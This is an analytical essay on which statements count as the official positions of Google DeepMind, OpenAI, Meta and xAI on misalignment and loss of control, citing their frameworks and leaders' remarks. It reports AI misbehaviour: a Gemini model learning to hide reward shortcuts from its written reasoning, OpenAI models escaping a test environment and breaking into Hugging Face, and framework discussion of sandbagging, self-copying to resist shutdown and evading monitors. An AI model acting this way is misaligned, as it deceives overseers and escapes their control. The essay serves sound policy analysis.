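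In sixteen months, the framework went from containing almost nothing on deception to covering loss of control. Legg's public remarks would have been a poor guide to that change, because he had been talking about the danger since before Google bought DeepMind.

The framework sets thresholds, while Google's report on a newer model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), describes observed behaviour. Google described a training run in which it accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts whenever its written reasoning mentioned them, which taught the model not to mention them. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game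 its grading.

This bears directly on Patel's question about training deception and complicates Legg's answer, because checking a system's reasoning works only if the developer has not taught the system to leave things out of it. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, so on this point the company has published a more specific position than Legg's.

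### Four claims

| Claim | Legg | Google DeepMind and Google documents |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems may become misaligned without anyone intending it | Getting a system to learn the right values is "the challenge" (2023) | One of the two risks the 2025 paper concentrates on |
| They may deceive | Reinforcement has "some dangerous aspects" (2023, when asked about deception) | In the framework since February 2025; silent shortcuts reported in October 2026 |
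| The harm could be extinction | Yes; AI was his "number 1 risk for this century" (2011) | Included in the 2025 paper among examples of severe harm |
| How likely that is | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", if AI is badly done (2011) | No probability in the paper or the framework |

The company's documents are more detailed than Legg's remarks on the first two claims, so there is little reason to quote him instead. His remarks match the documents on the third. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" gives risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as a clear example of severe harm. Legg is one of its authors, so a reader can also cite it for his view.

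Legg adds a number only on the fourth claim, and his estimate of 5% to 50% is old, conditional and so wide that he was mostly expressing ignorance. A comparison of developers that listed it as Google DeepMind's estimate would misrepresent both the company and Legg. The company treats extinction as possible, but neither its 2025 paper nor its framework contains a probability.

His best-known forecast is about timing. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, assuming no war or other disaster, and he repeated the figure to Patel for AGI. He gave it again in September 2026 for "minimal AGI", according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview. He explained minimal AGI, the lowest level on a scale running up to full AGI, in *The arrival of AGI* (2025), a conversation with the broadcaster Hannah Fry. Digg reported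 that on 25 November he raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%. None of these figures is a probability of harm, though a reader who thinks AGI is dangerous may take an earlier date to mean a higher risk.

### An institute with a disclaimer

On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a website for essays on AGI. Legg is its managing editor and directs it with Demis Hassabis, now Alphabet's chief scientist, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. In their launch essay, the three list cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, together with "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

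A notice on the site describes the essays as "conversation starters" that reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view", although few people are better placed than the three directors to speak for Google DeepMind, Google and Alphabet together. The directors also warn that contributors "will not always agree" and will probably change their minds (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*).

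By contrast, Google (2025) introduced the 2025 paper on its own blog by saying "we're sharing our views on AGI safety and security". Shah and Dragan helped write that paper, and they also wrote one of the institute's first essays, *The case for reasoning transparency*, which overlaps with it in subject and discusses monitoring written reasoning for scheming and deception. The paper can reasonably be read as Google's position because Google called its contents "our views", but Google has expressly declined to adopt the essay.

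There may be a commercial reason for the caution. According to 凤凰网, Shah and Dragan worried in the essay that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reveals less of its reasoning. They thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep models transparent and that regulation could help. If this were an official statement, Google would be criticising a rival's flagship model and inviting regulators to act, probably against Google too. The disclaimer lets two senior safety researchers make the criticism without committing the company to it.

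The institute has also republished Hassabis's July essay on a standards body for frontier models, so the essay now carries the disclaimer that it is not Google's official view. Hassabis was head of Google DeepMind when he wrote it, and the disclaimer can't change the capacity in which he wrote, but it shows that Google does not want readers to treat the proposal as its policy now.

In a Financial Times interview that coincided with the launch, Legg said that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and he called Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". Hassabis, who had already endorsed Amodei's call, was more enthusiastic, but neither man ran Google DeepMind by then. Their remarks show that senior people there were open to a slowdown, but not that Google DeepMind had decided to support one.

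### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Loss of control in self-improving systems is a more urgent worry if the systems have already begun to improve themselves. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The News International reported that Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains.

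These two statements could both be true, although they look contradictory. Suppose researchers used to raise the index by ten points a quarter on their own. The remaining problems are harder, so researchers now add six points and AI tools add the other four. The index rises no faster than before, yet AI accounts for 40% of the gain. The News International's headline was also about faster Gemini releases, and a company can release models more often without improving them any faster over a year.

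The explanations for Gemini 4 Argon are harder to reconcile. Argon scored above the trend, and in October Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu was referring to Argon, he gave a different cause for the same result. But he may instead have been describing progress in the six weeks after the report.

Legg could set aside his 2023 answer as a personal opinion, but Kavukcuoglu can hardly do the same with his November remark, because he runs Google DeepMind and the causes of its recent progress are among his responsibilities. By the tests of authority that apply to any spokesperson, both his remark and the October report are company statements. The report is better evidence of the rate of progress because it includes measurements, while the interview is more recent and may better reflect the leadership's thinking. Constantin mentions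 that another DeepMind executive had linked AI spending to self-improving machines as early as August, so Kavukcuoglu was not the first to raise the subject. A fair account of the company's position would include the October finding and the November remark with their dates, and would not use either to correct the other.

### The safety team, Google DeepMind, Google or Alphabet?

DeepMind's founders once tried to keep decisions about AGI out of Google's hands. 9to5Google, citing an article in the magazine 1843, described a contract from before the acquisition that gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might build. The account came from one unnamed person, and the board's members were not publicly known. If the contract worked as described, DeepMind's position on AGI could have prevailed over Google's. That is hard to imagine since the 2023 reorganisation. In his letter to staff,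 published by Google DeepMind, Hassabis described a "unit" with a scientific board to oversee the progress and direction of research, and referred employees to a separate note from Pichai.

The law also deals mostly with Google and Alphabet rather than with Google DeepMind itself. Google is the signatory of the European code of practice, and Alphabet files the reports that investors can sue over. In its annual report for 2024, Alphabet treated harm from AI mainly as something that could damage its reputation, cost it money or expose it to liability, as companies usually do in risk factors. The 2025 paper, written by staff of the same group, instead discusses the permanent destruction of humanity. Comparing Alphabet's annual report with Anthropic's S-1 therefore gives only weak evidence that Google worries far less about misalignment than Anthropic does. Much of the difference arises because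 Alphabet is a conglomerate that earns most of its revenue from advertising, and misalignment is a risk that one of its units studies.

Pichai has been more direct when speaking. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability of catastrophe. Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" but was optimistic because he expected people to unite against the danger if it became serious. He gave no number and did not separate misaligned systems from other causes. He is the only person with authority to speak for both Google and Alphabet on almost anything, but he was answering a question about civilisation, and treating his answer as either company's assessment of its own models would go too far.

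Hassabis separates the causes more clearly. According to a listener's notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, he distinguished misuse by people from AI itself "going off the rails", and thought the two needed different solutions. He placed himself "in the middle" between people who see no risk and people who see a lot. A French headline, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026), quotes him as giving disaster a "non-zero" probability. Almost everyone who has thought about the subject could accept that, whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 60%. Critics quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* likewise complained that he acknowledged in his July essay that experts disagree, but did not mention that some put the chance of total catastrophe at around 5% and others at 50% or more.

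Until August 2026 Hassabis could state Google DeepMind's view as its chief executive. He is now Alphabet's chief scientist and may have some authority to speak for the parent company about research, but Kavukcuoglu decides what Google DeepMind will do. Legg's title did not change, but he has never had the authority to commit the unit on his own, let alone Google or Alphabet. The 2025 paper he signed is therefore better evidence of Google DeepMind's position than any of his interviews, because the company published it and Google called its contents "our views".

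## Which texts speak for OpenAI?

Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023, so his authority to speak for it is rarely in doubt. It is harder to tell which statements are still current, because Altman and his colleagues have described the dangers of AI in about a dozen prominent texts since 2015, and the company seldom retracts an old one when it publishes a new one.

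### From a personal blog to the Senate

In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He ranked it above an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In another post that year, he considered safeguards such as developing it on computers with no network connection. He was "not very optimistic" that they would prevent anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link" (quoted in MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*).

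Both posts predate OpenAI, so neither can have been its position at the time. Altman could have made the first one official on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee as OpenAI's chief executive. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the sentence about humanity, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

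In his testimony, Altman neither repeated nor retracted his 2015 warning about extinction. The testimony is good evidence that OpenAI thought AI could do great harm, but it doesn't make that warning the company's position.

OpenAI had been more direct three months earlier. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on the company's site under his name, Altman noted that some people consider the risks fictitious and wrote that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". This is closer to a commitment than an assertion, because it describes how the company will act while it is unsettled whether the risks are real.

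Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI later called another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a doomer in court, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that also accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, complained that the company was contradicting its own long-held positions. A company's lawyers have authority to speak for it in its own case, but they speak to win. Someone can also call Russell a doomer and think that extinction is possible, so the remark is weak evidence of OpenAI's view of the risk.

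### When the authors have left

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team in a post by the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. They warned that superintelligence could lead to the disempowerment of humanity "or even human extinction". They wrote that existing methods depended on people supervising AI, and that because people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team but did not retract the post.

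Whether the post still states OpenAI's position depends on the sentence. OpenAI published the warning about extinction in its own name in 2023 and has not withdrawn it, and the resignation of two employees doesn't change whose statement it is. The sentence about "current" techniques refers to those of 2023. OpenAI has since changed how it trains and supervises models, so the post can't be quoted as its view of the newer methods.

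The post's four-year commitment runs until July 2027, but the people who were to carry it out have left. Without a newer statement that OpenAI still intends to do the work, a reader should treat the pledge as a record of what OpenAI planned in 2023. The post is mostly evidence of what Sutskever and Leike believed, and neither of them now influences what OpenAI's leaders think.

A signatory's departure matters less when other signatories stay. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023, and it was still on the company's site in June 2026. Among other measures, they proposed an agreed limit on how fast the most advanced AI may improve each year. Altman and Brockman made a related proposal in November 2026, so the governance post is better evidence of OpenAI's current thinking than the superalignment post, even though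 OpenAI never reissued either.

In *Our principles*, published on OpenAI's site in April 2026, Altman (2026) promised that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He also called OpenAI's past hesitation to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, "a misplaced worry". Readers of his post therefore know that the old warning about GPT-2 no longer represents the company's position. OpenAI has published no similar note about the superalignment post.

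### "How we think about safety and alignment"

OpenAI's unsigned strategy page has an unusually clear claim to be official, because the company ends it by inviting comments from people who "may not agree with OpenAI's current position". On the page, OpenAI divides failures of AI into misuse, misalignment and disruption of society. It describes the risks of each as ranging "from already present to speculative", and the worst of them as "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". The second phrase covers all three kinds of failure, so it isn't an assessment of misalignment in particular. OpenAI gives no probability, but it warns against assuming "alignment by default", the idea that today's training methods will be enough.

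The company also says on the page that it has changed its mind about how AGI will arrive. It once expected a single leap, and now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from what happens.

The response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is about both OpenAI's strategy and how OpenAI presents it. Its author wrote it for a series whose contributors speak only for themselves, so the arguments are not necessarily MIRI's. The author first complains that OpenAI doesn't explain what it believes about the pace of AI or why it changed its mind. OpenAI calls progress continuous, which sounds manageable, but it also expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, until the world differs more from today's than today's does from that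 of the 1500s. The author infers that OpenAI has got itself into "a difficult PR corner" because it makes decisions it would once have condemned, so it has to claim a change of mind, but it has no consistent new position.

The second complaint is about omissions. The page does not mention extinction or OpenAI's own 2023 statement that existing techniques would fail. It also recommends secure containment without the caveat that a superintelligent system could probably get around it. The author compares the page's use of scientific uncertainty to a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement on global warming. Finally, the author objects that OpenAI relies on future AI to solve alignment, an approach the company itself calls "not yet proven". The author argues that this leaves critics to prove the danger when OpenAI should have to prove safety.

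Anyone can verify the omissions, and the author is right that a company which has warned of extinction should explain why its main page on alignment leaves the word out. But one page is far from enough to support the inference about motives. There is also a simpler reading of "continuous" that removes the contradiction. If OpenAI released a modestly better model every two months for three years, the world could change enormously through eighteen small steps, and the company would have a chance to learn from each one. Two months may still be too short to learn anything useful.

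The author also takes OpenAI to mean that only building frontier models can yield meaningful evidence about alignment. OpenAI makes the weaker claim that it wants to learn from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which leaves a role for theory. The author also cites Altman's 2015 post as evidence that "the company itself" has acknowledged hazards, but he wrote it before OpenAI existed. The superalignment post supports the point much better.

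thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, likewise thought OpenAI's assumptions about gradual progress were far too strong, and objected even more to the idea that AI will remain a mere tool. But he called the page's five core principles very good and asked other developers to publish similar documents. His reading shows that someone can reject OpenAI's reasoning on the page without concluding that it is evasive.

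### Two frameworks

OpenAI's best-known safety framework is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI treats misalignment separately because it concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The company considers misaligned models and malicious users the two main ways a dangerous capability could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

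OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework places several abilities that would make a misaligned model more dangerous in a lower tier of "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not give the same kind of thresholds. These abilities include acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly on tests, copying itself while resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. Even so, a reader on LessWrong, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought this version was much better on alignment than its predecessor, which the reader said had "one extremely frustrating sentence" on the subject.

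The framework is a company text. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under it, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra, a new model, came close to the highest cybersecurity threshold. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. Even if the newspaper was right, the framework would still bind OpenAI, because its authority comes from the company's leaders and board.

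OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it designates this document, not its better-known framework, as its framework under California's SB 53. The document uses the law's threshold for harm, which is much lower than the better-known framework's. It treats loss of control as a separate category and includes misalignment among the causes. OpenAI divides this category into three tiers. The lowest covers models that deceive only when testers push them to, and the highest covers models whose monitors cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

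In another framework besides the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from loss of control. The tiers there describe capabilities and contain no probabilities, so OpenAI may have an official estimate of the likelihood that it has not published in that framework. A reader who consulted only the Preparedness Framework might conclude that OpenAI does not track loss of control as a separate risk.

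### Blogs and essays

The phrase "potentially catastrophic" in the footnote on OpenAI's alignment research blog comes from OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), a company post. Anyone quoting the phrase should cite that post.

OpenAI now publishes much of what it learns about misalignment on its main site and in the company's voice. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) introduced a procedure for disclosing misaligned behaviour, together with six reports from the previous six months. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) described the company's internal monitoring, which runs from probes of a model's internal activity, through AI reviewers and investigators, to a human response. These posts are better evidence than the research blog of what OpenAI acknowledges about its own models, though reports of past behaviour are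 not forecasts.

Altman also speaks for OpenAI on his personal blog. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) he wrote that "we are a superintelligence research company", which is hard to read as a private opinion. He named solving alignment as the first step towards a good future and did not estimate the chance of failure. *Our principles* is an official text, despite having a single signature, because it is on OpenAI's site and uses "we" throughout. In it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve "serious alignment, safety, or societal problems" before going further.

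Essays by other leaders have become more official after publication. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in "An Alien Mind" that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which begins "Currently I believe". Later that month, OpenAI linked to the essay in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI cited "Jakub's essay" as evidence that AI is advancing quickly and that policy has to keep up. OpenAI has thus adopted Pachocki's general argument, but at least in those two passages it has not adopted his judgement that no lab, including OpenAI, has solved alignment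 well enough.

### The proposal of 30 November 2026

Altman and Brockman's call for limits on superintelligence is the most recent major statement. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself signed it with them. Because the company signed the statement and the post is on its site, there is little doubt that the statement is OpenAI's.

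Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it at the cost of human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower is better.

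The commitment is striking but hard to test, because the two do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI can point to one sacrifice, its September pause in training after an agent escaped its training environment. Yet Altman also wrote in the post that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

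In the post, Altman and Brockman argue that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". By OpenAI's own account, then, it could solve misalignment and still face loss of control. A reader who searches its texts only for the word "misalignment" would miss this part of its position.

| Text | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's blog, February 2015 | "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | No estimate; "probably" refers to the ranking |
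| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, February 2023 | "existential" | Left open; the company will act "as if" |
| Altman in the Senate, May 2023 | "significant harm to the world" | None |
| Superalignment post, July 2023 | "human extinction" | "could" |
| *How we think about safety and alignment*, 2025 | "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" | "already present to speculative" |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
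| Altman's blog, June 2025 | "serious" safety issues | None |
| *AI progress and recommendations*, November 2025, quoted on the research blog | "potentially catastrophic" | None |
| *Our principles*, April 2026 | "catastrophic harm" | None |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | OpenAI estimates it, but the risk tiers contain no figure |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Loss of humanity's control over its future | "may" |

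The wording about severity varies a good deal, and none of the texts contains a probability. The thresholds in the two frameworks are minimums for what counts as a severe risk, so they don't show that OpenAI now expects smaller disasters than it did in 2023.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

People can agree on which text is official and still disagree about what it requires. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

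If a model has High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", which means widespread use of the model by OpenAI's own staff. On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing such a model without these safeguards, and therefore of breaking its own framework and possibly California law.

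OpenAI bases its defence on the neighbouring column of the same table, which describes the risks that the requirements address. According to that column, a model that can bypass monitoring could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

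This reading is coherent, because the column of requirements is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and the only risk in that row that a misaligned model would create by itself is the one involving autonomy. But the cybersecurity requirement has no condition about autonomy, although OpenAI wrote other conditions into the list, such as external deployment. The requirement would also add little if it applied only to autonomous models, because the framework's separate entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any tracked category.

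The plain wording therefore supports The Midas Project's reading. The LessWrong reader had understood it the same way in 2025, before anyone had a stake in the answer, and described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, also saw no ambiguity. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project's own later account, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler saw none either.

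Under the stricter reading, OpenAI could still have argued that the model was too limited to cause severe harm on its own, because the framework accepts a lack of autonomous capability as an argument for safety. But it would have had to prove this. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as a benchmark of computer terminal tasks. It also admits that its monitoring of internal use came too late to prevent harm and would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report. OpenAI was cautious about cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but it treated the lack of proof of autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

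Some findings in the card make the missing test more important, though they do not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave it a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage ability, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on a model's inability. However, Apollo also found low rates of covert deception, and it ran short sabotage tests in which it told the model to do damage.

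OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Fortune's follow-up report in July mentions no ruling or penalty. Whether OpenAI broke the law also depends on which document was its framework under SB 53 in February, since the company now gives that role to the Frontier Governance Framework. If the Preparedness Framework was only a voluntary policy at the time, breaching it would not by itself have violated the duty to follow the framework required by SB 53.

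The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models reportedly operated independently for days, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that autonomy was no longer in doubt. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports a second dispute about wording, this time over the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI has promised to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models there, but he conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough, because one of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels".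 OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical, and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

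## What is the official position when leaders and documents pull apart, as at Meta and xAI?

OpenAI's leaders and its documents differ mostly in wording. At Meta and xAI they differ more, and in opposite directions. Meta's best-known scientist ridiculed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, but Meta now has a detailed policy on losing control of its models. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, but xAI, which he founded, has published much less about how it would keep control of Grok.

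### LeCun, Clegg and Zuckerberg

In October 2024, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." According to the Future of Life Institute's collection of leaders' remarks, he thought it pointless to worry about superintelligence when nobody had even a first idea of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat. Shane Legg had made a similar point in 2011 but still ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, while LeCun concluded there was nothing to worry about yet.

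Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the debate to a "moral panic". His job was to present Meta's views to governments, so his remark is more plausibly the company's position than LeCun's is.

Mark Zuckerberg was milder in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, where he said he worried more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", such as a hostile government. He thought the concern about bioweapons made sense, but he classed deception by models among "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused on risks it could already see. That spring he also said that nothing developers would build in the next year would come close to posing an existential risk. The forecast only ran into 2025, so quoting it now without its date would be misleading.

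His 2026 essays, on concentrated power and on overblown concerns about AI, have much the same emphasis. He evidently accepts that people must secure control over superintelligence, since the non-profits suing Meta quote him on the subject. But none of these remarks suggests that he expects people to lose control.

### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its first safety framework while LeCun was still in his post. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates that version to 3 February 2025. The framework covered catastrophic outcomes, but Meta did not announce "a new section" on loss of control until 2026. LeCun's dismissal of that risk was therefore compatible with the framework of his time, since a company can prepare for terrorists using its models and still think the models will never be dangerous by themselves.

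The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is much harder to reconcile with his view. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and "cannot feasibly regain" the ability to do so. Meta applied this version to Muse Spark, which launched on 8 April (Fortune, 2026).

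Meta starts from the controls it has today and considers how they could fail. It does not try to list the disasters that might follow. The first control is its ability to judge a model before release, which could fail if AI development accelerated until new behaviour appeared faster than Meta could test for it, or if models consistently behaved differently in tests and in use. The second is its ability to monitor a model in operation, which could fail if the model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them. Meta lists model abilities that would make these failures possible, such as working out that a test is under way and recognising "potential misalignment between its goal and that of its evaluators".

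When deciding whether to include a risk in its framework, Meta looks for a causal path to catastrophe that it can identify and simulate. By including loss of control, the company has in effect asserted that such a path exists. In a footnote, it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once a system stopped performing as intended. This doesn't flatly contradict LeCun, because a catastrophe need not be extinction, and Meta notes that the outcomes in the framework need not reflect what its current models can do. But Meta would be unlikely to design tests for loss of control if it considered the whole subject nonsense.

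Some of Meta's commitments are firmer than others. If a model could contribute substantially to one of the scenarios once deployed, Meta says it will deploy it only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to the level it calls "moderate or lower". If further development alone could contribute, Meta says it will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". It promises to protect the weights of such a model as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows it to limit protection for business reasons.

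Meta has since applied the framework to its own models. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable in all three areas covered, including loss of control. In July, Meta (2026) rated the loss-of-control capabilities of Muse Spark 1.1 as "moderate or lower" even before safeguards. Unlike LeCun's and Zuckerberg's general remarks, these assessments are official assertions about particular models.

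The documents are weaker evidence of what leaders believe. SB 53 already required large developers' frameworks to cover models that evade control, so Meta had a legal reason to write about the subject whatever its leaders thought.

### Were LeCun's remarks ever Meta's position?

LeCun's public statements could reasonably count as Meta's official position. He held the company's most senior scientific title, AI was his subject, and Meta kept him in the post while he made them. Mary, the protester in Lackey's example, became a spokesperson in a similar way. Clegg and Zuckerberg also leaned toward LeCun's view.

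However, a chief scientist's authority to speak for a company covers research, not whether the company regards its own products as a danger to humanity. Zuckerberg, who could speak for Meta on anything, called the risk of deception theoretical and distant, a much weaker claim than LeCun's "complete B.S." In 2024 it was fair to write that Meta's leaders publicly played down existential risk, but not to attribute LeCun's certainty to the company.

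LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. OpenAI's superalignment post still counted as the company's position after the people who wrote it left, because OpenAI had published it. LeCun, however, had given his opinion to the press. A writer can still cite his remark as what Meta's chief AI scientist said in October 2024, but should not cite it as Meta's view after he left unless the company repeated it. Even if he had stayed, the 2026 framework would have replaced his remark as Meta's position.

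If chief scientist Shengjia Zhao's signature on the employees' letter doesn't commit Meta to the letter's warning, then by the same standard LeCun's remarks didn't commit Meta to the opposite view.

### Musk's warnings and xAI's test

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. He founded xAI in 2023, and that September he told US senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". In 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%. All three statements are in the Future of Life Institute's collection, and in none of them does he distinguish the risk of misaligned AI from the risk of people misusing AI.

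In November 2025 Musk said that in the long term "AI's gonna be in charge", because he found it difficult to imagine people staying in charge of something far more intelligent than they are. He therefore expected humans to lose control, although he did not say that this would be a disaster. In September 2026 he backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down.

xAI's documents are much cooler. In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft framework covering malicious use and loss of control. It applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised an update within three months. The update, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August, more than six months later.

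In August, xAI also set a numerical limit for loss of control, based on a test called MASK. Testers ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it treats as true, then ask again while pressuring it to lie. For example, they might ask whether a drug passed its trial, then ask again after telling the model that it works for the manufacturer and has to protect sales. If the answer changes, the model has been dishonest. xAI would deploy a model if its dishonesty rate was below 50%.

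The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The objection is largely right. A model that lies under pressure is too compliant, whereas the worry about loss of control concerns a model with its own aims. Such a model could answer every question about drug trials honestly and still copy itself to another server. Honesty still matters because people who supervise a model rely on what it tells them, but passing MASK is little evidence that they could stop it.

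xAI did not keep to the limit for long. About a week after publishing the framework it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% according to its own model card. The company argued there that the result was not a serious concern, because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept the limit. It contains xAI's clearest official statement on misalignment, which is that AI systems may develop values "misaligned with humanity's interests" and inflict widespread harm. But in the same document xAI calls exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", less than two months after its founder had said things were heading towards AI being in charge.

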